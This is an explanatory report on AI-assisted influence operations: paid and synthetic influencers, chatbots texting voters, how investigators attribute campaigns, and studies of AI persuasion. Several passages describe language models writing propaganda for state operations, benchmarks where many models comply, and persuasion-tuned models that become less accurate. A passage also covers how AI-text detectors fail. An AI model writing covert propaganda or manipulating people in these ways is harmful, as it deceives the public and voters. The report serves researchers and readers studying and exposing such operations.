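Few people seem to have visited the sites by choice. When Poulson checked, the video featured on Allyvia's homepage had 364 views, and the most popular one on a related YouTube channel had about 8,900. Low view counts matter less if the material is meant for chatbots. The Social Design Agency had much the same aim when it planned to feed unlabelled imitation encyclopaedias to AI platforms. The label on the sites may not help people who get the material through a chatbot. As The Intercept pointed out, they would have to ask for the sources, follow the link and scroll to the bottom of the page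 to learn who paid. The contract and the view counts don't show whether any chatbot changed its answers.

SparkFire's chatbots exchange text messages with Americans on behalf of supposed "peace" organisations and send them links to Parscale's websites and videos. The company claims a "conversion rate" of 45%. The Intercept took this to mean that the messages persuaded almost half the recipients, but marketers also use the term for a click or a sign-up.

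The public record includes only part of this output. The U.S. Department of Justice's register lists almost 40 filings of campaign material from Clock Tower X between late May and early August 2026. One filing can cover many advertisements, but a reader could not reconstruct 5,000 variants a month from these filings, let alone a private exchange between a chatbot and a voter.

### Bridges Partners

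Havas also hired Bridges Partners, a company that two Israeli consultants had set up in Delaware in June 2025, to recruit American influencers for Israel. The Forward's *Israel’s secret ‘Esther Project’* reports a price schedule that allowed payments of up to $900,000. Bridges Partners would receive $60,000 in advance for recruitment and planning, and another $140,000 as the first five or six influencers began posting. Havas would then pay up to $250,000 a month for influencers, production and agency costs, and a final $50,000 for wrapping up and reporting. Each influencer would publish about 25 to 30 posts a month.

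Responsible Statecraft's *Israel is paying influencers $7,000 per post* calculated its headline figure by subtracting the firm's administrative costs from the $900,000 budget and dividing the remaining $552,946 by 75 to 90 posts, which it took to be the output from June to September. But three influencers making 25 to 30 posts each would produce 75 to 90 in a single month. If 75 to 90 is a monthly figure, the price per post was far lower. Five influencers posting 25 times a month for three months would produce 375 posts at about $1,475 each, and that would still include production costs. The budget also ran until November.

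HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, also disputed the estimate in *Are Pro-Israel Influencers Really Being Paid $7,000 Per Post?* London Freelance Branch, part of Britain's National Union of Journalists, concluded that the evidence did not quite support the estimate.

The owners' descriptions of their work add little. In Bridges Partners' *Short Form Registration Statement* (2025), Uri Steinberg, who owns half the company, wrote that he would help promote "cultural interchange" between the two countries. He gave no figure for his pay, which would depend on what remained after project expenses. The American Conservative identified some of the consultants the firm had paid, several of them from a network of evangelical Christians around Trump, but Responsible Statecraft could not establish who the influencers were. Without their names, a follower cannot connect any particular post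 to the contract. Cleveland-Stout, in *Groups demand Israeli influencers register as foreign agents*, reported calls for the government to make the influencers register too.

### Paying real people to post

Campaign finance records are a better source of prices for domestic politics. Reporters for The New York Times searched them for payments to influencers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) reprinted the results. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each, and one of them received $400,000. His rival Katie Porter spent $139,500 on 12 influencers, including $25,000 for what appeared to be a single post. California requires influencers to disclose such payments, but some of the posts for Porter had no disclosure, and in seven cases the disclosure appeared only in a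 hidden part of the comments. Porter said her campaign had reviewed and coordinated all paid posts and complied with the law.

The records also show payments passing through intermediaries. Steyer's campaign hired a digital strategy firm, which hired a Los Angeles company, which paid a talent agency that represented the progressive influencer Josh Greene. The reporters could follow the chain because California requires campaigns to report payments to subcontractors, which federal campaigns do not have to do. Greene told the reporters that he accepts money only from candidates he would support anyway, and called for clearer disclosure rules.

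Some campaigns instead hire unknown creators through companies such as SideShift, which connect creators with clients who want hundreds of similar videos in the hope that one will spread. The Times found at least 87 people registered with SideShift who had posted for one of three Democratic campaigns, mostly without mentioning payment. One woman, who lives in Missouri, promoted Steyer in dozens of videos, for which his campaign recorded a payment of $1,320. Weeks later, on another account, she complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and urged people to vote for a Senate candidate there. On a third account, she talked about Wisconsin. SideShift said it advises creators to follow disclosure rules and wants the law to be more explicit.

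An agency may also tell creators that they need not disclose payment. Activate HQ, recruiting for Majority Forward, a group linked to the Democrats' main Senate fund, told a Michigan TikToker this and said that her posts would not mention the group. Majority Forward said the message had explained the federal rules and that it had followed them. Most other political buyers do not have to disclose such payments either, because only four states require it.

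Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, uncovered a network of conservative influencers promoting articles about AI on X. Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' practices. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns that appeared to come from Urban Legend, a marketing company, and involved more than 80 influencers. Several of the articles they promoted defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, while others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Most of the posts did not mention payment. One post that did mention it named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president and two prominent technology investors. Urban Legend declined to comment.

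Dowdell identified the company, Urban Legend, from its links. They took readers to articles through a tracking address that recorded which influencer had sent them, and many of the final web addresses contained the company's name. He found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI. Under its December 2023 terms, the company pays creators only for each click, sign-up or donation, which makes it harder to profit from fake likes, though fake clicks might still earn money.

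The links do not show who paid, because Nvidia, an allied group or an investor could have paid for an article that helps Nvidia. Some influencers may already have agreed with the articles, but the payment is still relevant to a reader who wants to know why 80 people are recommending the same article.

The same kind of marketplace can serve foreign policy. In May 2025 the Atlantic Council's DFRLab linked South African X accounts to a paid-influencer marketplace. The accounts had attacked Ukraine's president for declining a ceasefire and had earlier joined a campaign promoting pro-Russian narratives.

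### Renting influencers who do not exist

Doublespeed, a San Francisco start-up, sells the use of AI-generated influencers instead of hiring people. In October 2025, 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* quoted the company's offer to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". The start-up said it ran the accounts on physical phones so that its content would "appear human" to the platforms' algorithms. A person does the last 5% of the work, and AI does the rest. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an investor. According to a summary of the article, the service costs between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, and the company claims not to support political efforts.

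On a16z's *Doublespeed* page, the company claims that one person can now do what took a 30-person team and $40,000, at a tenth of the cost. Ynet's *Public opinion for sale* reports a founder's claim that one client got 4.7 million views in under a month from 15 accounts. That many fake TikTok views would cost about $6,600 at Surfshark's list price, so Doublespeed's subscription is good value only if most of the viewers were people. The company also said that about 6,000 businesses were waiting to use the service, according to *矽谷新創擁抱虛無主義 AI農場成社群行銷新常態* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The article added that the accounts still needed human help.

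Outsiders know more about Doublespeed's actual business because it was hacked. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* describes how a hacker gained control of more than 1,000 of the company's phones. The hack exposed at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts promoting products, often without the required notice that the posts were advertisements. This confirmed that the service existed, though the hack exposed far fewer accounts than the "thousands" on offer. Doublespeed did not respond to 404 Media. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports a second breach in 2026, in which the intruder tried to make the accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist".

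All the known clients were selling products, and none of this shows a political campaign using Doublespeed. But its refusal of political work is a company policy, and the phones and software would work the same way for a candidate. Buyers can also make influencers themselves with a Higgsfield tool that puts a character they design into existing videos, as *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers* (Angelo, 2026) reported in October.

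### Hidden sponsors and false speakers

An audience needs to know who paid for a message of this kind and whether the speaker is real. Clock Tower X's websites name their sponsor, which puts them outside the definition of an influence operation even if the disclosure is in small print. Urban Legend's influencers are real people, but most of their posts hid the payment. Doublespeed's influencers are invented. The SideShift creator who claimed three home states is harder to classify, because she is a real person who played a fictional Michigan voter. An Indian candidate's authorised voice clone raises the opposite problem, because the candidate approves the words but never spoke them.

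Clock Tower X's contract comes closest to covering the whole range. Besides the labelled sites, the firm agreed to place pro-Israel messages in Salem Media's programmes. Salem did not answer when Responsible Statecraft asked whether it would be paid and how the messages would appear. SparkFire's chatbots text Americans on behalf of organisations that The Intercept describes as "supposed". The Intercept does not report whether the texts named Israel.

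Havas bought an even wider mix of services for the same client. Its subcontractors included SKDK, a public relations firm close to the Democrats, whose $600,000 contract covered a "bot-based program" to amplify pro-Israel messages on Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. After Sludge reported on the filing in September 2025, SKDK said it was ending the work and had done only media relations. Israel paid it $150,000. Reporters could ask about the bot programme because SKDK had disclosed it in a public document, which a firm like Team Jorge would not do.

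SKDK's sister company Targeted Communications also worked for Israel through Havas, for $9.9 million. It spent nearly $2 million on X advertisements and bought $7,500 of space in the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. The site said it had not realised that the buyer, listed under the Hebrew acronym LAPAM, was the Israeli government's advertising agency. Targeted Communications itemised these purchases in its filing, but listed payments of $500,000 and $250,000 only as going to a "U.S.-based consulting firm", without stating their purpose. It did not respond to Responsible Statecraft.

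## Tracing output to a tool, an operator and a client

Clock Tower X's client is public because American law required the firm to declare it. Investigators of a covert operation have to start from public posts, pictures, websites and accounts and work back towards whoever paid.

Identifying the tool, the operator and the client takes separate evidence for each. Millions of people use the same few AI models, so identifying the model barely narrows the search for an operator. An operator may have several clients, or none if it posts for its own profit. Even a contract proving that a ministry hired a firm may not show which accounts the firm ran for it.

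Investigators often trace output to a tool but not to the operator or client. In September 2026, pictures that seemed to show Donald Trump kissing a White House aide drew millions of views. Nover and Waldvogel (2026) reported in *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes* that detection tools from OpenAI and Google had helped them identify the pictures as AI-generated. The White House blamed Democrats, but the reporters found no clear origin.

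### Which tool made the content

The best evidence is often something the operator forgot to remove. In November 2024, *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, described more than 50 accounts that posed mostly as Americans and Canadians and promoted pro-Israel posts. At least 35 of the accounts had portraits that were probably AI-generated, and four still carried the watermark of the same image generator. The watermark identifies the generator but not the person who used it.

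When content has no watermark, investigators look for visible mistakes or run detection software. Mistakes become rarer as the models improve. Platform labels help little, at least on TikTok. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* estimates that TikTok labels less than 1.38% of the AI content on its service, and finds that accounts specialising in such content leave about half of it unlabelled.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) summarises the well-known weaknesses of software for detecting machine-generated text. Detectors trained on labelled examples do well on similar text but badly on text from other models, on other subjects or in other languages. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a reference model, so the result depends on which model the investigator picks. Others test how small changes affect a text's probability, and they lose accuracy once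 somebody has edited the text. Watermark detection works only if the generator added a watermark.

A detector that scores well in a laboratory can do much worse on a real campaign. False alarms are also a bigger problem when most of the material is genuine. Suppose 1,000 posts out of 100,000 are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 900 synthetic posts and 1,980 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Investigators can rarely calculate these rates for a live campaign, because they don't know for certain which posts are synthetic.

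### A test on 2,646 propaganda articles

Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that impersonated news outlets between December 2024 and December 2025. Viginum and Recorded Future had already linked the sites to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516 and its network of sites, CopyCop. The team compared the articles with 2,385 on similar subjects by human journalists at the Ouest-France press group.

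The researchers first used a language model to search the propaganda for leftover instructions, and found some on 50 of the 84 sites. One article opened with a ten-point checklist in English, according to which the model that wrote the article had rewritten the source in French, removed references to other media, condemned President Macron and Ukraine's leadership, and described Vladimir Putin favourably. Another 115 articles contained the model's comments on its own task. In another 81, mostly on one site, it had adopted a persona, such as an expert with 30 years of experience. A further 42 contained stray English, which is weaker evidence. One example, an invitation to subscribe by e-mail, could have been added by website software.

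Together, these make up about 9% of the articles. The other 91% may still be AI-generated, since a careful operator would delete such leftovers. Repetition supports this possibility, as nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. The propaganda also quoted people about a third as often as the newspapers did. This fits the instruction not to mention other media, although human-written propaganda may quote few people too.

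To identify the model, the team tested Recorded Future's (2025) conclusion that CopyCop was probably running uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own machines. Language models tend to change AI-written text less than human text when they rewrite it, so the team had seven models rewrite both sets of articles with seven different prompts. They scored each rewrite as 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character changes between the original and the rewrite, and L is the length of the longer text. A score of 1 means that the model changed nothing.

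All three Llama models changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, as expected if Recorded Future's claim was right. Two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, did the same, and the gap was widest for Mistral itself. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the articles, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. Icard and colleagues conclude that the operation probably used Llama 3 and possibly Mistral as well. The test may be unable to tell the two families apart.

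The study gives no error rate for either method. Its counts of leftover instructions are approximate because it did not check them against human judgements. The rewriting test compares averages, and the difference between the two sets of articles explains only about 2% of the variation in scores, averaged over the seven models. That is enough to detect a pattern across 5,000 texts but far too little to judge a single article. The two sets also differ in purpose and style, either of which could affect how much a model changes the text.

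The checklist is the strongest evidence in the study because it shows that a model wrote the article and what the operator wanted from it. It does not show who the operator was. Earlier investigations had established that, and Icard and colleagues started from their findings.

### Who ran the accounts

Platforms can compare logins, devices and payments. Outside researchers usually have only creation dates, posting times, web domains and website code. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), for example, uses this kind of evidence. The company found more than 50 fake accounts on X, created on 6 and 7 September 2026, that posted in bursts timed to the second. More than 1,000 others, most of them created on a single day in October, spread the posts. Links in the posts led through shared servers to copies of one Israeli and two French news sites. The copies' domains were all registered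 on the same day in May 2025.

Alethea attributed the network to Doppelgänger with high confidence. Matching dates and bursts of posts show that one operator controlled the accounts. To name that operator, investigators also need a connection to something they have already identified, such as a known server or a method seen in earlier campaigns. A server is better evidence because an imitator can easily copy a method but can't easily get into somebody else's server.

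The DFRLab researchers were more cautious about attributing the X accounts with watermarked portraits. Those accounts had much in common with a network that Meta had linked months earlier to the Israeli firm STOIC, including their messages, fake American and Canadian identities and generated faces. But the researchers wrote that it was unknown whether the two networks were connected. The accounts often shared graphics from a group recruiting online volunteers for Israel, so people outside any firm were also promoting the same messages.

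### Who paid

Accounts and servers rarely reveal the client, so investigators depend on contracts, payment records and people with inside knowledge. Payments are hard to follow when they pass through an intermediary or through a cryptocurrency service that pools its customers' money. Payments for the NATO centre's test purchases went through a cryptocurrency service of this kind.

When observers have no evidence linking output to a tool, an operator or a client, they tend to ask who benefits. This is a reasonable way to list suspects, but it doesn't reliably identify the right one, because several people usually want the same outcome.

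### STOIC

In the STOIC case, investigators and reporters eventually named a tool, an operator and a client. After the Israel-Hamas war began in October 2023, the researcher Marc Owen Jones and DFRLab noticed more than 160 accounts promoting a supposed citizens' group, United Citizens for Canada, which claimed that Muslim immigrants were imposing religious law. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, had used its models to write articles and comments. Meta said it had removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts connected to the firm. CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry* reported that Meta had relied on "technical and behavioral indicators" and would not describe them, in case doing so helped operators avoid detection.

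Outsiders therefore could not check Meta's finding, but FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, soon published evidence they could check. Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza*, an NPR story, describes five websites with pro-Israel material aimed mostly at young, progressive Americans. One rated American universities as safe or unsafe for Jewish students. The sites shared an internet address, which is weak evidence because hosting companies often put unrelated sites on one machine. Their publicly available code was much stronger evidence, because it contained STOIC's domain name and referred to a user whose name resembled that of a STOIC co-founder.

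A name in code can mislead, since a developer may reuse a template or plant a competitor's name. In this case, OpenAI and Meta had separately identified the same firm from records in their own systems, so coincidence is very unlikely.

None of this evidence identified the client. On the day FakeReporter published its findings, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had ordered the campaign. According to CyberScoop, the newspaper said the ministry had hired STOIC and dedicated at least $2 million to the campaign. Michigan Public describes the $2 million as the firm's payment, so the amount STOIC received is less certain. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the reports and accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers. STOIC did not respond to NPR.

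### The pro-Nvidia network

*Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, by Tyler Johnston in Model Republic (November 2026), describes a network of more than 400 accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mostly to support Nvidia, the chipmaker Huang runs, and to oppose limits on selling its advanced chips to China. Dozens of accounts replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former US official who advocates those limits. After the Financial Times published a damaging report about Huang, six accounts defended him in nearly the same words.

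The posts are good evidence of coordination, and the article links to archived copies. X lists about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States, but it warns that the location "may not be accurate" for nearly all of those, which suggests that the operator was hiding its real location.

Model Republic traces the network to Koios, an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The publication is linked to campaigners at the Midas Project, so it has an interest in a story that embarrasses Nvidia. That is a reason to check its attribution, but not evidence that the attribution is wrong.

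An earlier story about Koios shows how attributions can fail. In September 2025 the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that Koios had been involved in a public relations campaign for Qatar and that the American businessman Elliott Broidy was a partner in the firm. Two months later it retracted the story in full. CTech's *Koios* (2025), a page on the newspaper's English-language site, records that Calcalist had found no evidence that Broidy took part in any such campaign and said he was only a passive investor. The explanation concerns Broidy, but the retraction also covers the claim about Qatar. The retraction does not show that this claim was false, but the story can no longer be used as evidence of whom Koios worked for.

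Even if Koios ran the accounts, that would not identify the client. The network also supports the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that the operator has more than one customer. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had so far failed to find their source, which implies that Nvidia did not knowingly pay for them.

The influencers whom Model Republic linked to Urban Legend also defended chip sales to China. If both attributions are right, two unrelated operators made the same argument.

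### The Evin prison videos

On 23 June 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed Evin prison in Tehran between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 12:05, during the attack, an X account posted a video of an explosion at the prison entrance. Several news organisations republished it as real, and BBC Persian later called it fabricated. Half an hour after the video was posted, related accounts began telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates.

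*We Say You Want a Revolution*, a Citizen Lab report by Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), traced the video to a network of more than 50 accounts. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025. About half had registered with e-mail addresses from one unusual domain, which the researchers could not identify. At least three-quarters of the posts came through X's desktop site, and their timing matched a normal working day in the Middle East. The researchers were highly confident that the accounts were fake and coordinated, and that professionals were almost certainly running them.

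To decide who those professionals were, the researchers compared three explanations and marked each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each, a method that makes analysts look for evidence against their favourite theory. They judged that the Israeli government, acting directly or through a contractor, was the most likely explanation, but wrote that they "cannot conclusively attribute" the operation. They thought the US government was a poorer fit because the posting hours did not match and the network had promoted a pro-Israeli account. They thought another government unlikely because it would probably not have known about the bombing in advance. The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's questions for *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*.

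The argument depends heavily on whether the operators knew about the attack beforehand. The fake video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, one minute before the earliest ordinary footage the researchers found on X. A short AI video can take only minutes to make, and the researchers accept that a professional group could conceivably have worked that fast without warning. A second video, professionally edited, followed within an hour of the last strike. Together, the two videos are stronger evidence of advance knowledge than either would be alone, but quick publication will become weaker evidence of preparation as video tools get faster.

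The researchers could not tell whether an Israeli agency did the work itself or hired a firm. If the agency did the work itself, the operator and the client were the same. The researchers said X's limits on outside access had kept them from data that could settle the question. They sent X a list of the accounts but had received no reply by the time they published.

People who took part in an operation can supply information that is missing from posting patterns. Dawn summarised an Israeli press investigation of a separate Persian-language campaign that promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Some of those involved reportedly felt pressured to promote a minister from Israel's ruling Likud party as well. The accounts' data would not show that pressure, which is much better evidence of who was giving the orders.

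### The pro-Trump avatars

Nobody has identified the operator of the AI-generated Trump supporters who appeared on TikTok before the American midterm elections. Tiffany Hsu reported in April 2026 that The New York Times had found at least 304 accounts. Typical posts showed an attractive woman or man talking to the camera about politics. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all spoke the same line, with the same ungrammatical caption. Some of the posts had more than 500,000 views, and Trump had reposted content from at least one of the accounts.

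Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen accounts on three platforms, and Alethea helped find more on YouTube. Several groups of accounts clearly belonged together, with the same characters, sound effects and profile pictures, but that does not show that one operator ran all 304 accounts. A caption can spread because one person posts it everywhere, because several people buy the same template, or because people copy a successful video.

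The experts Hsu consulted could not tell whether the accounts came from a hired content farm, a foreign operation, an experiment or something else. The Republican National Committee said it was not involved, but many others could have been the client. The operators might also have had no client and been trying to make money by selling the accounts or from views.

A commercial explanation is plausible because similar-looking networks have turned out to be businesses. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) traced nearly identical videos attacking Democrats to a new kind of video company that employs actors and uses AI to write scripts. The videos reached millions of viewers, so people would watch such material whether or not a campaign ordered it.

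Other investigators have identified an operator's rough location but not its name. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) examined at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that put AI voices and altered lip movements on real influencers' faces to provoke Canadians over the trade war with the United States. Their 3,201 videos got 22.1 million views in about three months. The researchers concluded that people outside North America were almost certainly running the network. If so, the client could still have been Canadian or American, since either could hire a foreign firm.

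### False leads, subcontractors and new names

Some operators plant misleading clues. The Russian network behind the International Burke Institute, for example, presented it as Israeli. Fake videos in 2024 similarly blamed Ukraine for Russia's operations. According to Alethea, at least 420 automated X accounts helped spread such claims. One of the videos used Microsoft's branding and a fabricated statement by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat. A viewer who saw only that video might have thought the experts had changed their minds.

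Other false leads come from wishful thinking. When strikes hit data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that bots supporting Trump's movement, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK had fallen silent. Graphika's analysts checked and found no notable decline in activity, according to the company's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

An account's history can also mislead investigators if the account came from a supplier. One account in the DFRLab network had earlier shared a Bengali poster supporting a political movement in Bangladesh. That does not show that the network's operator was Bangladeshi, because the account probably belonged to a real user before somebody hijacked or bought it.

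Engagement sellers create a similar problem. Fittarelli and colleagues found 70 accounts that had reposted both an AI-generated presenter's video and posts from the Evin network, and all 70 appeared to be bought engagement. The same overlap would appear if the presenter and the network were unrelated customers of one seller. The researchers had only medium confidence that the two were working together, based partly on videos both had posted.

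Subcontracting can also hide who is in charge. DomainTools, a company that tracks internet infrastructure, thinks the SDA plans Doppelgänger's messages and campaigns while Structura manages its technical systems, though it could not establish the exact chain of command. Anyone who traced only the servers would find Structura and might miss the SDA.

Firms and accounts also change their names. CyberScoop reported that the Instagram account for STOIC's supposed Canadian citizens' group dated from 2019 and had changed its username at least five times. A company can close and its staff can continue under another name, which breaks the trail in business registers. Investigators may still connect the two companies if the new one uses the same code, servers or people. But that would not prove that the old company's clients had moved to the new one, or that the old investors had any part in it.

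### How analysts express doubt

Readers easily confuse analysts' statements of probability with their statements of confidence. Words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" describe the probability that a claim is true, while "high confidence" usually describes the strength of the evidence behind a judgement. Organisations in this field do not all use the same scale, so one company's "high confidence" may not match another's.

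The Evin study shows how hard likelihood terms can be to interpret. Fittarelli and colleagues rated Israeli responsibility as highly likely and American responsibility as having a "medium-high" likelihood. If exactly one of those governments was responsible, the two probabilities can't both be above 50%. The ratings make more sense as a ranking of explanations, and the report's text makes a much stronger case for Israeli over American responsibility than the ratings suggest.

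A confidence rating also applies only to the claim attached to it. Alethea had high confidence that Doppelgänger was behind the October 2026 network, but that rating would not cover a claim about which Russian official had approved the network. News headlines often say that a country "was behind" a campaign when researchers have identified only a contractor there or a time zone.

Published evidence lets outsiders judge an attribution for themselves. Meta's finding about STOIC turned out to be well supported, but when the company announced it, outsiders had to trust Meta. FakeReporter pointed to code that anyone could read, although the user profile it cited soon became inaccessible.

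## Whether the campaigns change opinions

Investigators can name a campaign's operator and client without learning whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. Claims about "impact" are hard to compare because people use the word for four different things. Output is what an operation produces, such as articles, videos and comments. Reach is the number of real people who see it. Persuasion is how much those people change their views as a result. Outcome is a vote, law or other decision that the campaign changed.

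An operation can publish a lot of content and reach many people while its effect remains uncertain. At its height around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll factory, had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but researchers still debate its concrete impact.

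Some studies of AI propaganda test whether models will write it but not whether it persuades anyone. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Depending on the model, between 9% and 91% of the responses restated the claim or made it worse. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) asked three models for propaganda, and the study's detector classified 99% of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda. Both studies suggest that a firm would have little trouble finding a model to write for it.

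### Reading an article

In December 2021, researchers at Georgetown and Stanford surveyed 8,221 American adults for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three new articles on each subject. Each respondent read articles on two of the subjects, and also said whether they agreed with the main claims about the other four, which they had not read about. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

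Among respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended point. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the original propaganda. When the researchers also improved the prompts and counted only the best of the three articles on each subject, 52.7% agreed. That last figure overstates the model's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing the survey results. An operator would have to test articles on readers first to get the same benefit.

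The 19-point increase is large, but it measures persuasion under favourable conditions. The respondents had to read the article, they answered straight afterwards, and most had probably never thought about the claim. Some may simply have reported what they had just read. Goldstein and colleagues think their estimate may be too low for actual campaigns, since later models write better and a propagandist can show people many articles instead of one.

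### Talking to a model

Conversation persuades people more than reading does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points compared with the control group. These points measure movement along a scale of agreement, so they are not comparable with the share of people who agreed in the GPT-3 study.

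Some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its written message, which implies that reading alone moved people by about seven points. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained, or roughly four of the original ten points.

Much of the study examines what makes a model persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model increased its effect on opinions by only about 1.6 points. Training aimed at persuasion could do more. The researchers built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change a person's mind, then had it choose from at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An influence firm could therefore get that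 performance without going through an AI company.

Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence moved opinion more than any other instruction, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 points for simply asking it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would not deter a firm with no reputation to protect.

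Personal targeting, which firms like to advertise, added little. Giving the model information such as a participant's attitudes, age or party added 0.4 points on average and always less than one point. GoLaxy's profiles of American politicians may therefore be less useful for writing messages than its documents imply. Profiles may still help a firm decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

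Later models have been more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the models moved people's views about five points more than the human experts did, across nearly 20,000 conversations. They also got people to give more real money to charity, a stronger test than a rating on a scale. In another study Tadepalli describes, models changed voters' views before American, Canadian and Polish elections, with several times the effect of typical political advertisements.

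Few known influence operations do anything like this, since most of the accounts in takedown reports post, comment or share. SparkFire's chatbots, which exchange text messages with Americans under Clock Tower X's contract with Israel, come closer. Nobody outside the company has published a controlled test of their effect, and the recipient of a text message can ignore it much more easily than a paid participant can leave an experiment.

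### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a fake American news site run by a Russian operation, gave researchers a rare chance to study a real campaign as it adopted AI. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and the American site The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September they began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because some articles contained traces of the instructions given to the model.

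Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI’s impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The researchers excluded the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, with more on crime, guns and international news. The researchers could not rule out that something else in the operation had changed at the same time.

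Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults to compare how persuasive the site's articles were before and after its operators began using an AI model. They used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from. A sample of this size could miss a small loss of quality. Even so, the operators more than doubled their output without a loss that readers noticed, using a model that is now very old.

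The study measured output and persuasion but not how many people read the site. The articles it tested were mostly there to make the site look like a real publication. DC Weekly existed to plant invented stories, such as one about the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts, and it ran a steady supply of ordinary news around them. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story on social media. A survey about the ordinary articles cannot show how much AI contributed to the spread of that story.

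### Reach in real campaigns

Most exposed commercial campaigns seem to have reached few people. Fazze's memes got almost no likes, none of the posts from the operator that Anthropic banned in 2025 went viral, and IntelEye's founder admitted that his agents had little success. Better production does not necessarily help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked research institute, built with ChatGPT, that had papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear. Its posts still reached few people. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had mainly increased the speed and scale of campaigns, although researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated and deceptive.

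The campaigns that reached large audiences are exceptions, and they usually depended on something besides fake accounts. Archimedes gained millions of followers after paying for advertisements. The Russian campaign Storm-1516, which planted the yacht story, uses influencers who already have followers, and it is the campaign whose reach has been measured best.

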